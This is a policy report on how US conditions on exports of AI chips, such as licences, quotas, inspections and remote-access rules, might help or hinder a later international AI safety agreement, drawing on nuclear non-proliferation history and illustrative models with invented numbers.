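# Does unilateral conditional access to AI help or hinder later international safety agreements?

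## What is conditional access to AI, and what would a later safety agreement need?

Conditional access to AI is the supply of advanced AI chips, computing power or AI models to recipients who accept terms set by the supplier's government. These terms may include licences, inspections, checks on where the chips are and promises about use. The United States, the main supplier, already sells to much of the world in this way. The United Nations, some governments and some researchers want an international agreement on the dangers of advanced AI. It is unclear whether one state's conditions make such an agreement easier or harder to reach.

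In November 2026 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, as Johnson reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). A Malaysian company now needs US government approval to fill a large data centre with these chips, while a qualifying American company building one in Malaysia needs no licence if the seller reports the sale, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

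A supplier state, such as the United States, is one whose firms or laws control a technology that others need. Its access regime is the set of licences, conditions, checks and penalties it uses to grant or refuse access. An excluded state is one that the supplier refuses, or one with no place in the group that sets the terms. Many of the countries in between, such as Malaysia and Indonesia, are non-aligned states, allied with neither the United States nor China. Thailand is on the same list even though it is an American treaty ally, so alliance alone does not decide who faces conditions. The Commerce Department's stated reason was a higher than normal risk that chips would be diverted elsewhere.

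The terms of access can change quickly. In November 2025 the United States let G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements under continuing American monitoring, according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Eight months later G42 no longer needed a licence. The department's reasons included Emirati help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, as Freifeld reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026). A supplier can also tighten its terms for diplomatic reasons, so buyers would prefer assurance of supply, a credible promise that access will continue as long as they meet the agreed terms.

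The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives national security and the worldwide adoption of American technology as the purposes of the November rule. The regime did not begin as a step towards a treaty, so any help it gives in reaching an international agreement will be a by-product.

### Why chips and models can carry conditions

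A government can attach conditions to AI chips because they are physical goods that few companies make. Nvidia and a few other companies design them, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces most of them, and one Dutch firm, ASML, sells the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. Developers need thousands of these chips to build frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models. The other main ingredients are data and algorithms, which anyone who has them can easily copy. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that chips are the easiest of the three to place under controls that an outsider can check.

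A supplier has less control over chips after delivering them. The buyer can resell the chips, or keep them and rent out their computing power over the internet to a customer the supplier would have turned away. One proposed remedy is location verification, a technical check that a chip is in or near the place its licence allows.

Most users of a leading commercial AI model never hold a copy. They send requests to the developer's servers and get answers back, so the developer can monitor their use, limit it, or cut them off the same day. (The exception is models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because nobody can recall published weights.) Chips, by contrast, keep working after relations sour, and inspectors can count them. How quickly a supplier can cut off access probably matters for the argument over trust, because a state that depends on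 a foreign model gives its supplier much quicker leverage than a state that has bought foreign chips, and has more reason to worry about assurance of supply.

### What an agreement might contain, and what it would need

Proposals range from modest to drastic, with incident reporting at the modest end. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for more openness about serious incidents and near misses at a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026. He also asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. Shared risk tests would go further, because governments would have to agree on how to find out whether a model is dangerous. Guterres asked the Security Council for something similar the next day, when he called for common baselines for frontier systems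 and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

The most drastic agreements would limit training, the long computation in which a model learns from data. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the full text of one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers think that AI far beyond human ability could cause human extinction. Their draft measures training in floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. By their figures, training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit, so the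 ban would forbid new training runs at a scale companies had already reached.

Any of these would need participation, verification, enforcement and a reason for members to stay in, though in very different amounts.

Broad participation matters most for limits on training, because a state that stops alone only loses its position to competitors. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that if both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. An agreement on incident reporting, by contrast, could be useful with only a handful of members at first.

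Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping to an agreement. In September 2026, Guterres warned that pauses which are "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" would not address the problem, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. How much can be verified depends on what the agreement covers. Harack and colleagues judge that states could verify an agreement to share AI chips today, provided that the sender can tolerate some risk of misuse, but would need about five years of serious effort before they could verify rules about what data centres compute. Conditional access looks much more like chip sharing, and an official who can confirm where a chip is still does not know what it is computing.

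Enforcement means penalizing those who break the rules. Scher and colleagues list sanctions, visa bans, export controls on chips and the inputs for making them, and, as a last resort, action to disrupt a forbidden project. In their draft, then, refusal of supply continues under the agreement as a tool that members use together against states that stay out.

Members also need a reason to stay in. The same draft offers them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The value of this offer depends on each state's outside option, meaning what it can get without joining, for example from a rival supplier or its own industry. A state with no other source of computing power will accept many conditions to keep its access, but the offer is worth far less to a state that can buy from a rival without conditions.

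### Two rival claims

The argument for conditional access is that it builds skills and procedures that a later agreement could use. The supplier has to learn to count chips, trace who owns a data centre and inspect it. The recipient has to keep records and admit inspectors. If governments later want an agreement, they could multilateralize these arrangements, which means moving control of the rules or checks from one state to a body or agreement in which many states have a say. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adds that export controls concentrate chips in fewer countries, which reduces the number of governments whose cooperation a verification scheme needs.

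The argument against conditional access is that conditions lead other states to distrust the supplier and look for alternatives. A draft American rule from early 2026 shows what they might object to. Foreign firms seeking up to 100,000 chips would have needed their own government to give assurances to Washington, and installations of up to 200,000 could have faced visits from American export control officials, according to Alper and Nellis of Reuters. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department withdrew the draft in March. A critique from Fudan University in Shanghai predicted that the rule would involve prior review, which it called "one-way transparency". Applicants would have had to disclose sensitive commercial information, including the purpose of the data centre. Prime Minister Mia Mottley made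 a similar complaint as host of the Barbados summit, saying that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, as Xinhua reported.

Both claims could be true. An access regime could produce good inspection tools while leaving some governments unwilling to let anyone use them. Much then depends on how much trust an agreement needs. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that the two countries can make a pact without trust if each has enough confidence that the other is also constrained. If that is right, resentment does less damage than the second claim implies, and working checks are worth more. But a government would still have to admit inspectors, and its past treatment by the supplier could well affect whether it does.

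Even if an access regime offended no one, it might hinder a later agreement by making one look unnecessary. Scher and Thiergart observe that if strong export controls and very strong cybersecurity preserved the American lead, the United States could govern frontier AI through domestic law alone, at least for a while. A government that believed this would have little reason to negotiate.

### What would count as help or hindrance

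The right comparison is with what would have happened if the supplier had attached no conditions. Nobody can observe that, but we can still describe what a difference would look like.

The simplest and crudest measure of an agreement is how many states join. An agreement with 150 members that left out either the United States or China would miss much of the AI development it was meant to address, so states that can train frontier models or make AI chips must count for more.

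A second measure is how intrusive a check members accept, which could be anything from an annual questionnaire to inspectors in the server hall. The access regime will have helped if states used to American site visits accept checks from an international body that they would otherwise have refused. It will have hindered if they refuse those checks because they learned from the visits to expect inspectors to spy or seek commercial advantage.

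Speed also matters, because AI is improving quickly and a good agreement could come too late. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress towards global governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis. If so, conditions on access to chips would have little effect on when an agreement is reached, but they could affect what negotiators have ready to use when the crisis comes.

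The last measure is whether members keep to the agreement. States that signed only because they had no other source of chips may leave or cheat once they find one.

These measures can conflict. Conditions might quickly bring a dozen dependent partners into a strict agreement but deter China from joining for a decade. Whether that counts as help depends on where one thinks the danger lies, not just on how many countries sign.

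### Why the evidence is indirect

As of early December 2026, no binding international agreement limits the development of frontier AI. The closest is a convention on AI that the Council of Europe (2026) describes as the first legally binding international treaty in its field. It aims to ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it does not limit training and is not yet in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, and one ratification, by the European Union in May 2026.

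The UN has forums for discussing AI but no rules governing it. In 2024, all 193 member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a general commitment to cooperate, and in August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, 2026). Neither body can limit what a company or a state builds.

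So the evidence has to come mostly from older technologies that a few suppliers once controlled, above all nuclear technology. Any lesson for AI is an inference from that history, and the comparison is imperfect. Better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same chips each year, whereas a bomb always needs some minimum amount of plutonium.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise to accept inspections and never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the treaty affirms their right to peaceful nuclear energy, and all members commit to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith. Nearly every state has joined. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

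The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957, before the treaty. It promotes civil nuclear technology and applies safeguards, which are inspections and material accounting to check that nuclear supplies are not used for weapons. Inspectors compare a state's records with their own measurements on site, and use seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. The agency cannot impose sanctions, but its Board of Governors can report a state to the UN Security Council, which can impose them.

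A supplier group is a set of exporting states that agree on common export rules without a treaty. The best known, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Its members agree on guidelines by consensus, and each applies them through its national law. The group is less one-sided than a single supplier's regime because no exporter can write the rules alone, but states that only buy have no vote.

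## What conditions does the United States now put on AI chips?

AI chips have no equivalent of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Bureau of Industry and Security, a single office in the US Commerce Department, issues the rules and has changed them several times since January 2025. Over that period, a Malaysian company planning a large data centre went from needing no licence to facing a national quota, then back to needing no licence, and then to needing one.

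American law applies to these chips even though most of them are made in Taiwan. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over goods that foreign factories make with American technology, which covers practically every advanced AI chip. The exporter, such as Nvidia or a company that builds servers with its chips, applies to the bureau for a licence and names the buyer and the intended use. Anyone who later resells the chips, or passes them to a new owner in the same country, may need a licence too. The bureau's officers can visit buyers, but the seller does the everyday checking and must identify the customer and the customer's owners.

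One condition has remained in place since November 2023, at least on paper. Exporters need a licence to supply AI chips to any company that has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, chiefly China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains that this rule applies wherever the chips are located, so exporters also need a licence to supply a Chinese company's branch in Singapore.

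### Three groups of countries

The AI Diffusion Rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, was the most ambitious version of the regime. The rule, which the Biden administration published in its last full week in office, sorted every country into one of three groups. Eighteen close allies and partners, including Britain and Japan, could buy almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under arms embargo remained barred from buying. The rest, from Malaysia to Poland, needed licences and were subject to a national cap equal to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027, though small orders did not count towards it.

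The limits applied to American companies too. A cloud provider that wanted blanket approval to build abroad could place no more than 7 per cent of its AI computing power in any one middle-group country. The rule also introduced a control on model weights. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary, this covered only certain advanced models whose developers keep the weights private.

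Almost none of this happened, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The rule had taken effect on 13 January, but companies had until 15 May to comply, according to a summary on JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' briefings. The law firm Morrison Foerster mentions protests from industry and from American partners and allies. The administration promised a replacement but did not repeal the rule, and for the next year exporters could not be sure which parts still applied.

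NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the May 2025 announcement created an opening for sales to Chinese companies' operations outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) closed it with guidance dated 31 May 2026. The bureau reasoned that the licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies was older than the Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule had never suspended the requirement. Data centres could keep using the chips they already had. NTD reported that it was unclear how many chips had shipped in the meantime. Export licensing is supposed to record where chips go, so a year of records may be missing for the buyers that worried the US government most.

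### Approved buyers and government promises

Licensing every shipment is slow. Under the Validated End User programme, the bureau can instead vet a foreign company once, in advance, and exporters can then ship to it under a general authorization. The bureau extended the programme to data centres in October 2024. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the operator had to meet strict physical security and cybersecurity standards before any chips arrived. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reports that the host country also had to assure the US government that the technology would be "safe and secure".

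The data centre programme came closer to a nuclear supply agreement than anything else in the regime, because the host government made a promise of its own and the operator accepted continuing oversight. The Diffusion Rule rewrote the programme around the rule's ceilings, and the November 2026 rule then deleted the data centre framework, according to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026).

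Government assurances survived in deals with individual states. During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the UAE promised to bring its security regulations closer to American ones and to prevent diversion of chips. It also promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it was building at home. That November, the Commerce Department set security and reporting terms for G42 and Humain that followed the same pattern, with the companies reporting and American officials monitoring. Eight months later, the United States released G42 from licensing, partly in return for Emirati help in a war, which suggests that such terms are only loosely tied to AI safety.

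The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025, offers foreign buyers help on the condition that they take an American package of AI technology. Groups of American companies propose complete packages of chips, cloud services, models, security measures and applications for a particular country or region. The Commerce Department selects among the proposals, and federal agencies can help with loans and diplomacy. The packages must still comply with export controls, and the programme adds no inspections.

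### The H200 rule for China

In January 2026 the administration loosened the terms for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that export licenses would be refused with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, which is one generation behind Blackwell.

According to the law firm Pillsbury, an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each batch before shipment, and no company headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country may control the laboratory. The exporter may ship no more than half as much of the product to China and Macau as it ships to customers for use in the United States. The license application must also cover the Chinese buyer's physical security and how the buyer screens its own customers to prevent unauthorized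 remote use of the chips.

The laboratory is the only outside checker these rules provide for, and it examines the chips before they leave for China. After that, the bureau depends largely on what the buyer reports. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under licence, so there is little experience with even these checks.

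### The draft that lasted days

In early March 2026, reporters obtained a draft that would have required licences for AI chips almost everywhere, including in allied countries. The requirements increased with the size of the order. Orders of up to about 1,000 of Nvidia's newest chips would have faced a simple review, with some exemptions. Buyers ordering more would have had to seek clearance before applying. For orders of up to 100,000 chips, the buyer's government would have had to give the assurances that Alper and Nellis described. For orders of up to 200,000 chips, American officials might have visited the site. For larger orders still, the host government would have had to make strict security promises and invest in American AI.

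The Commerce Department withdrew the draft within days. If adopted, it would have given American officials experience of inspecting data centres in dozens of countries, including friendly ones. It focused scrutiny on the largest installations, as a safety agreement probably would. But its investment demand would have done nothing to prevent misuse, and a government that had to invest in American industry and admit American inspectors under the same licence could fairly suspect that the inspections also served commercial ends.

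### The rule in force since November 2026

The current rule is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it is already binding while the bureau takes comments until 19 January 2027. According to the bureau's announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

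The rule requires a licence to export AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. American buyers in the five countries are exempt, as are subsidiaries there whose ultimate parent is in the United States. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The rule also restores older licence requirements for countries that the bureau lists as security or missile-proliferation concerns. Sellers' monthly reports start on 1 December 2026, according to Gayed.

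The Diffusion Rule would have limited what American cloud companies could build in Malaysia. Now they have an advantage over Malaysian companies there. Diversion risk may justify some of the difference, since American prosecutors can reach an American parent company more easily. Even so, American companies do not have to meet the condition that Malaysian companies must meet.

The other main part closes a gap in the law on cloud computing. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces the gap to January 2009, when the bureau advised that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. The bureau repeated this advice in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could therefore rent them in a third country. Under the new rule, exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go to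 a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance.

Total processing performance (TPP) measures a chip's peak speed. It is the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. Nvidia's H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H200s, or roughly 200 to 330 Blackwell chips, depending on the version. Even 330 Blackwells would be less than 1 per cent of the 35,000 that the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy in 2025.

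At 40 per cent of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, 750 H200s would perform 10²⁴ operations in under six weeks. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban training above that total altogether. A Chinese company could stay below the American threshold and, given time, still train a model that the draft treaty would forbid, because the American threshold is based on how many chips a customer can use at once, while the treaty's limit is based on the total computation that goes into a model.

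The rule counts data centres that are networked to work as one together, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a customer's work among several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that the control also covers a later change of use, such as signing up a Chinese customer after the chips arrive, even if the company now holding the chips had no part in the original sale. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence to continue. The firm calls some of the bureau's claims about the legal status of those earlier arrangements contestable, so they may be challenged in comments on the rule or in court.

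Companies do most of the checking. Data centres, chip factories and exporters must investigate their customers, including indirect Chinese ownership. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. To use this exemption, somebody has to establish what a customer is running. This goes slightly beyond counting chips and towards checking what data centres compute, which Harack and colleagues thought would take years to verify properly. For now, the evidence will presumably be contracts and customers' declarations, which are much easier to falsify than a count of servers.

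The Bureau of Industry and Security says countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the American export control system. In the same text, it promises no corresponding benefits to countries that police evasion well.

Finally, the rule formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, which the bureau says was never enforced. This removes the country ceilings and the controls on model weights. According to Morrison Foerster, some parts remain, including an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The United States still has the legal authority to impose new conditions anywhere.

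### What Congress may add

The conditions described so far rest on decisions that an administration can reverse by itself, but Congress is close to writing some conditions into law. In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add three chip bills, which Beijing denounced, to the annual defence authorization bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for the measures for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*), which Faisal describes as the last approval the bills needed to join the package. As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the final text, so the Chip Security Act was not yet law and its wording could still change.

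The Chip Security Act, as Faisal summarizes it, would make the Commerce Department require either location tracking or stock checks for advanced chips sent abroad. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March gave the department up to a year to impose a "chip security mechanism" and let it choose the method. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that audits in this version need only be periodic, so a buyer who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the objection applies to any inspection system, and the Commerce Department could address it by ordering audits at short notice.

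The accompanying AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The third bill, the MATCH Act, covers chipmaking machines and would give partner countries 150 days to align their own controls with those of the United States.

Without waiting for the vote, Nvidia announced on 30 November that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits, as Faisal reports. Some buyers may therefore face location checks as a condition of sale before any law requires them.

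### The conditions compared

Exporters and the Commerce Department now receive the information these conditions produce. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 keeps licence applications confidential unless the secretary decides that disclosure is in the national interest, so an international inspectorate under a later agreement could not see them without American consent.

The same act exempts most licensing decisions from the court review that other American agencies face. An applicant can appeal a refusal, but only to the head of the bureau. The applicant is usually the exporter, so a foreign buyer depends on its supplier to appeal. No published condition requires the United States to keep supplying a buyer that complies, or to open American data centres to foreign inspectors. In the table, "internal" means an appeal within the Commerce Department.

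| Condition | Does it generate verification data? | Who holds the data? | Can the recipient appeal? | Does it bind the supplier too? | How long did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule ceilings | Would have: chip totals by country | Exporters, Commerce Department | Internal, for licence refusals; not against a ceiling | American companies, but not the government | Four months before Washington dropped it; never enforced; rescinded November 2026 |
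| Data centre approval (Validated End User) | Yes: security reviews and reports | Operator, Commerce Department | Internal | No | About two years on paper |
| Terms for G42 and Humain | Yes: company reports and American monitoring | The companies, US government | Internal | No | Eight months for G42 |
| American AI Exports Program | No new data | Not applicable | Not applicable; participation is voluntary | No promise of continued supply | Since July 2025 |
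| H200 rule for China | Yes: laboratory tests, sales volumes, customer screening | Laboratory, exporter, Commerce Department | Internal | The exporter, through the volume cap | Since January 2026; Nvidia has stopped licensed sales |
| Draft worldwide licence | Would have: site visits and government assurances | US government | Never settled | No | Days |
| Licences for five countries | Yes: applications, and sellers' reports on exempt American buyers | Exporters, Commerce Department | Internal | American-owned buyers report but need no licence | Since 19 November 2026 |
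| Limit on data centres serving Chinese companies | Yes: customer identity, ownership and computing power | Operators, exporters, Commerce Department | Internal | American operators abroad, but not the government | Since 19 November 2026 |
| Chip Security Act | Would: chip locations or inventories | Depends on the method chosen | Not settled | No, it covers chips sent abroad | Not law as of 4 December 2026 |

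## Why might one supplier's conditions make a wider agreement easier or harder?

A government that buys American chips today has no promise that supply will continue if it keeps to the terms. A later safety agreement could offer one, and the government would then have to decide whether to believe it. Roughly, a state joins if

*pA* + *S* − *I* ≥ *O*

Here *A* is the value of the access promised in the agreement, and *p* is the state's estimate of the chance that the promise will be kept. *S* is the safety the state gains from the agreement. *I* is the burden of inspection, including staff time, lost secrets and injured pride. *O* is the outside option.

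In this example with invented numbers, a state values access at 10 and sees a 0.9 chance that the supplier will keep its promise to provide it. Joining the agreement would also add 2 in safety and subtract 4 for inspection, so joining is worth 0.9 × 10 + 2 − 4 = 7. Staying out is worth 5, so the state joins.

Now suppose the supplier arbitrarily cuts off one of the state's neighbours. The state lowers *p* to 0.5 and starts paying for an alternative, which raises *O* to 6. Practice has meanwhile cut the cost of inspection to 2. Joining is worth 5 + 2 − 2 = 5, which is less than *O*, so the state stays out. The loss of trust subtracted 4, and cheaper inspection added back only 2.

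| Case | *p* | *A* | *S* | *I* | Value of joining | *O* | Does it join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut-off | 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 5 | Yes |
| After the cut-off | 0.5 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 6 | No |
| Trust recovers slightly | 0.6 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | Just |
| The supplier offers more | 0.5 | 12 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | Just |
| Inspection becomes cheaper still | 0.5 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 | Just |
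| The alternative disappoints | 0.5 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | Just |

Any one of the last four changes reverses the result, so the example can't support conclusions about a real state. But because *p* multiplies *A*, distrust reduces the value of the offer most when access is most valuable, and a bigger offer is an inefficient way to make up for it. At *p* = 0.5, the supplier has to promise two more units of access to raise the state's expected access by one.

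The inequality describes only the states that would receive access. Whether the supplier wants an agreement at all is a separate matter.

### How conditions could bring states in

A supplier has leverage over states that stay outside an agreement if it can lower *O* by refusing them chips. This works only if the holdout cannot buy comparable chips elsewhere and believes that the supplier will give up the sale and will resume supply once the holdout joins. A record of cutting buyers off makes the threat to refuse chips more believable but the promise to resume supply less believable, unless the supplier cuts off only buyers who broke a known rule.

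*Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier 2008) gives the best theoretical support for using leverage in this way. Verdier, a political scientist, models the Non-Proliferation Treaty as an exchange in which other states promise not to build weapons, and the nuclear powers offer technology and security guarantees and threaten sanctions. A treaty offers every member the same terms, so the terms must satisfy the most reluctant member, and the nuclear powers give everyone else more than was needed to get their agreement. Separate deals avoid this excess, but the nuclear powers have to negotiate each one.

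Suppose that five states would need payments of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to join, and that negotiating any deal costs 2 (invented numbers again). One treaty that pays all five the same amount must pay 5 each, so it costs 27 in total. Five separate deals cost 25. A treaty that pays 3 to each of the three easiest states, plus separate deals with the other two, costs 24. Verdier concludes that bilateral deals are an efficient part of a multilateral regime. Some states would need more than their membership is worth to the buyers, who leave them out and punish them.

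Verdier tested this using the dates when states ratified the treaty. A state in a long-running military rivalry with a neighbour ratified at a 41 per cent lower rate than a similar state without one. A superpower's promise to defend a state raised the rate by 71 per cent, except that members of the Rio Pact, the defence treaty between the United States and Latin American countries, were slower to ratify.

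The model assumes that all promises and threats are credible, which amounts to setting *p* at 1. That assumption is hard to accept for AI chips when the rules for a Malaysian company have changed three times in under two years. Because the model takes credibility for granted, it also cannot show whether a supplier's conduct damages trust.

Verdier also assumes that the suppliers act as one. This assumption fits advanced chips better, since they depend on a handful of firms in the United States and friendly countries. But the nuclear suppliers included both superpowers, whereas China is the main state that the American chip regime excludes.

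Suppliers can also disagree with each other. Between 1977 and 1991, the United States, Canada and Australia, which dominated the supply of uranium, were at odds with France, Germany and other sellers of fuel plants, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not meet for thirteen years. Verdier found that states ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty at about half the rate during this period as in the years before and after. But the suppliers reunited just as the Cold War ended, so we cannot tell from the data how much of the later rise in ratification was due to their unity.

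In Verdier's model, using sanctions to bring a state into an agreement can make the agreement harder to enforce later. A state that joined mainly to escape sanctions has little reward to lose if inspectors catch it cheating, so the penalty for cheating has to be higher. Suppose complying leaves a state 6 units worse off, and the suppliers offset this with a reward of 4 and a threatened sanction of 2 for staying out. If inspectors miss half of all cheating, the penalty for a state they catch must be at least 8. With a reward of 2 and a threatened sanction of 4, the penalty must be at least 10. If inspectors missed only a quarter of the cheating, penalties of 4 and 6 would be enough.

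So practice in inspection lowers *I*, and by producing better inspectors it also makes it safer to admit reluctant members. Both effects depend on the skills carrying over from export control to whatever the agreement covers, and on the early inspections going well. A company that has let American officials into its data centre without losing trade secrets has some reason to think inspection is bearable, but it has learned less about how an international inspectorate would behave.

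A club could also attract members as it grows. Each state that joins makes the agreement cover more of the danger, which raises *S* for the next, and if suppliers reserve their best chips for members, *A* is higher as well. This requires an initial group large enough to matter to outsiders. Verdier's results give modest support at best, with weak evidence that states followed their neighbours into the treaty and none that a growing worldwide membership drew them in. If AI is similar, Malaysia may care much more about whether Singapore and Indonesia join than about whether a hundred distant states do.

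Some states will refuse any offer that others would think reasonable. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that the superpowers had to collude to coerce such states, and could do so only because most others complied willingly. Their evidence includes a data set on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply with the nonproliferation treaty. On this theory, conditional access helps if it wins over most states with little effort and leaves few to coerce.

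The theory applies only if two superpowers both want to stop a technology from spreading. *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald 2017) collects several scholars' responses to it. Macdonald asks whether China would want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union did. The historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes the claim that trouble with newly nuclear allies, such as France and China, drove the superpowers together. He gives more weight to each superpower's new ability to devastate the other. If he is right, Washington and Beijing may cooperate on AI only when both feel vulnerable, and the terms on which Malaysia buys chips will have little effect on whether they do.

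The nuclear treaty also let the superpowers keep their own weapons. A limit on training frontier models would first affect American and Chinese companies, so the two governments would have to restrain themselves as well as others. Coe and Vaynman's theory fits better with a narrower agreement that kept certain dangerous capabilities from third countries.

### How conditions could keep states out

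Doubt about the supplier lowers *p* if states judge a new promise by how the supplier treated them under the old rules, which they may not do. The supplier's past conduct would matter less if the agreement let an international body decide whether to cut off supply. A state that depends on American licences might even join such an agreement because it distrusts the United States, since otherwise it would have to rely on American promises. Distrust therefore does the most harm to an agreement that leaves decisions about cutting off supply to the supplier.

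In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd uses game theory to show that trustworthy states can reassure each other through costly signals, which are steps that a state planning to exploit the other side would find too risky. This works only if trustworthy states will risk more for cooperation than untrustworthy ones. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested the model in laboratory experiments. Participants' behaviour changed in the directions the model predicts, but they cooperated less often than it implies.

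In a later book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Kydd explains how two states that would both rather cooperate can slide into conflict even when both reason correctly. Kydd calls such cases tragic but thinks that in most spirals of mistrust, at least one side deserves the suspicion. A buyer who doubts a supplier that keeps changing its terms may likewise be right, in which case better communication would not help.

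It seems plausible that trustworthy states will risk more for cooperation on AI, but less certain that other states would recognise those risks as signs of trustworthiness. If the United States opened its data centres to foreign inspectors, it would be taking a real risk, but a suspicious government might wonder whether it had declared them all. A law requiring the United States to keep supplying buyers who comply would be easier to observe. The present access regime includes neither measure, so buyers can learn a good deal from its conditions about what the United States fears, but very little about whether it will keep its word.

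Bell and colleagues (2023) argue that the United States has become less able to make and uphold nonproliferation deals, and will have to "pay more" for those it does make. In the inequality, *A* must be larger to make up for a smaller *p*. A supplier with a good record could get the same agreement with a smaller *A*.

Investment in alternatives raises *O*. This counts against conditional access only if a workable alternative is within the state's reach and the conditions led the state to pursue it. Some governments would build their own chip industry anyway, for profit or prestige, so export controls are not responsible for all of that investment.

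Gheorghe (2019) argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* that when buyers can choose between sellers, they can bargain for lower prices and looser rules of use, because each seller fears losing the contract. In the 1970s Romania negotiated with American and French suppliers for hot cells, shielded chambers in which technicians can recover plutonium from used fuel. It bought from the French, who offered a better price and less intrusive inspections.

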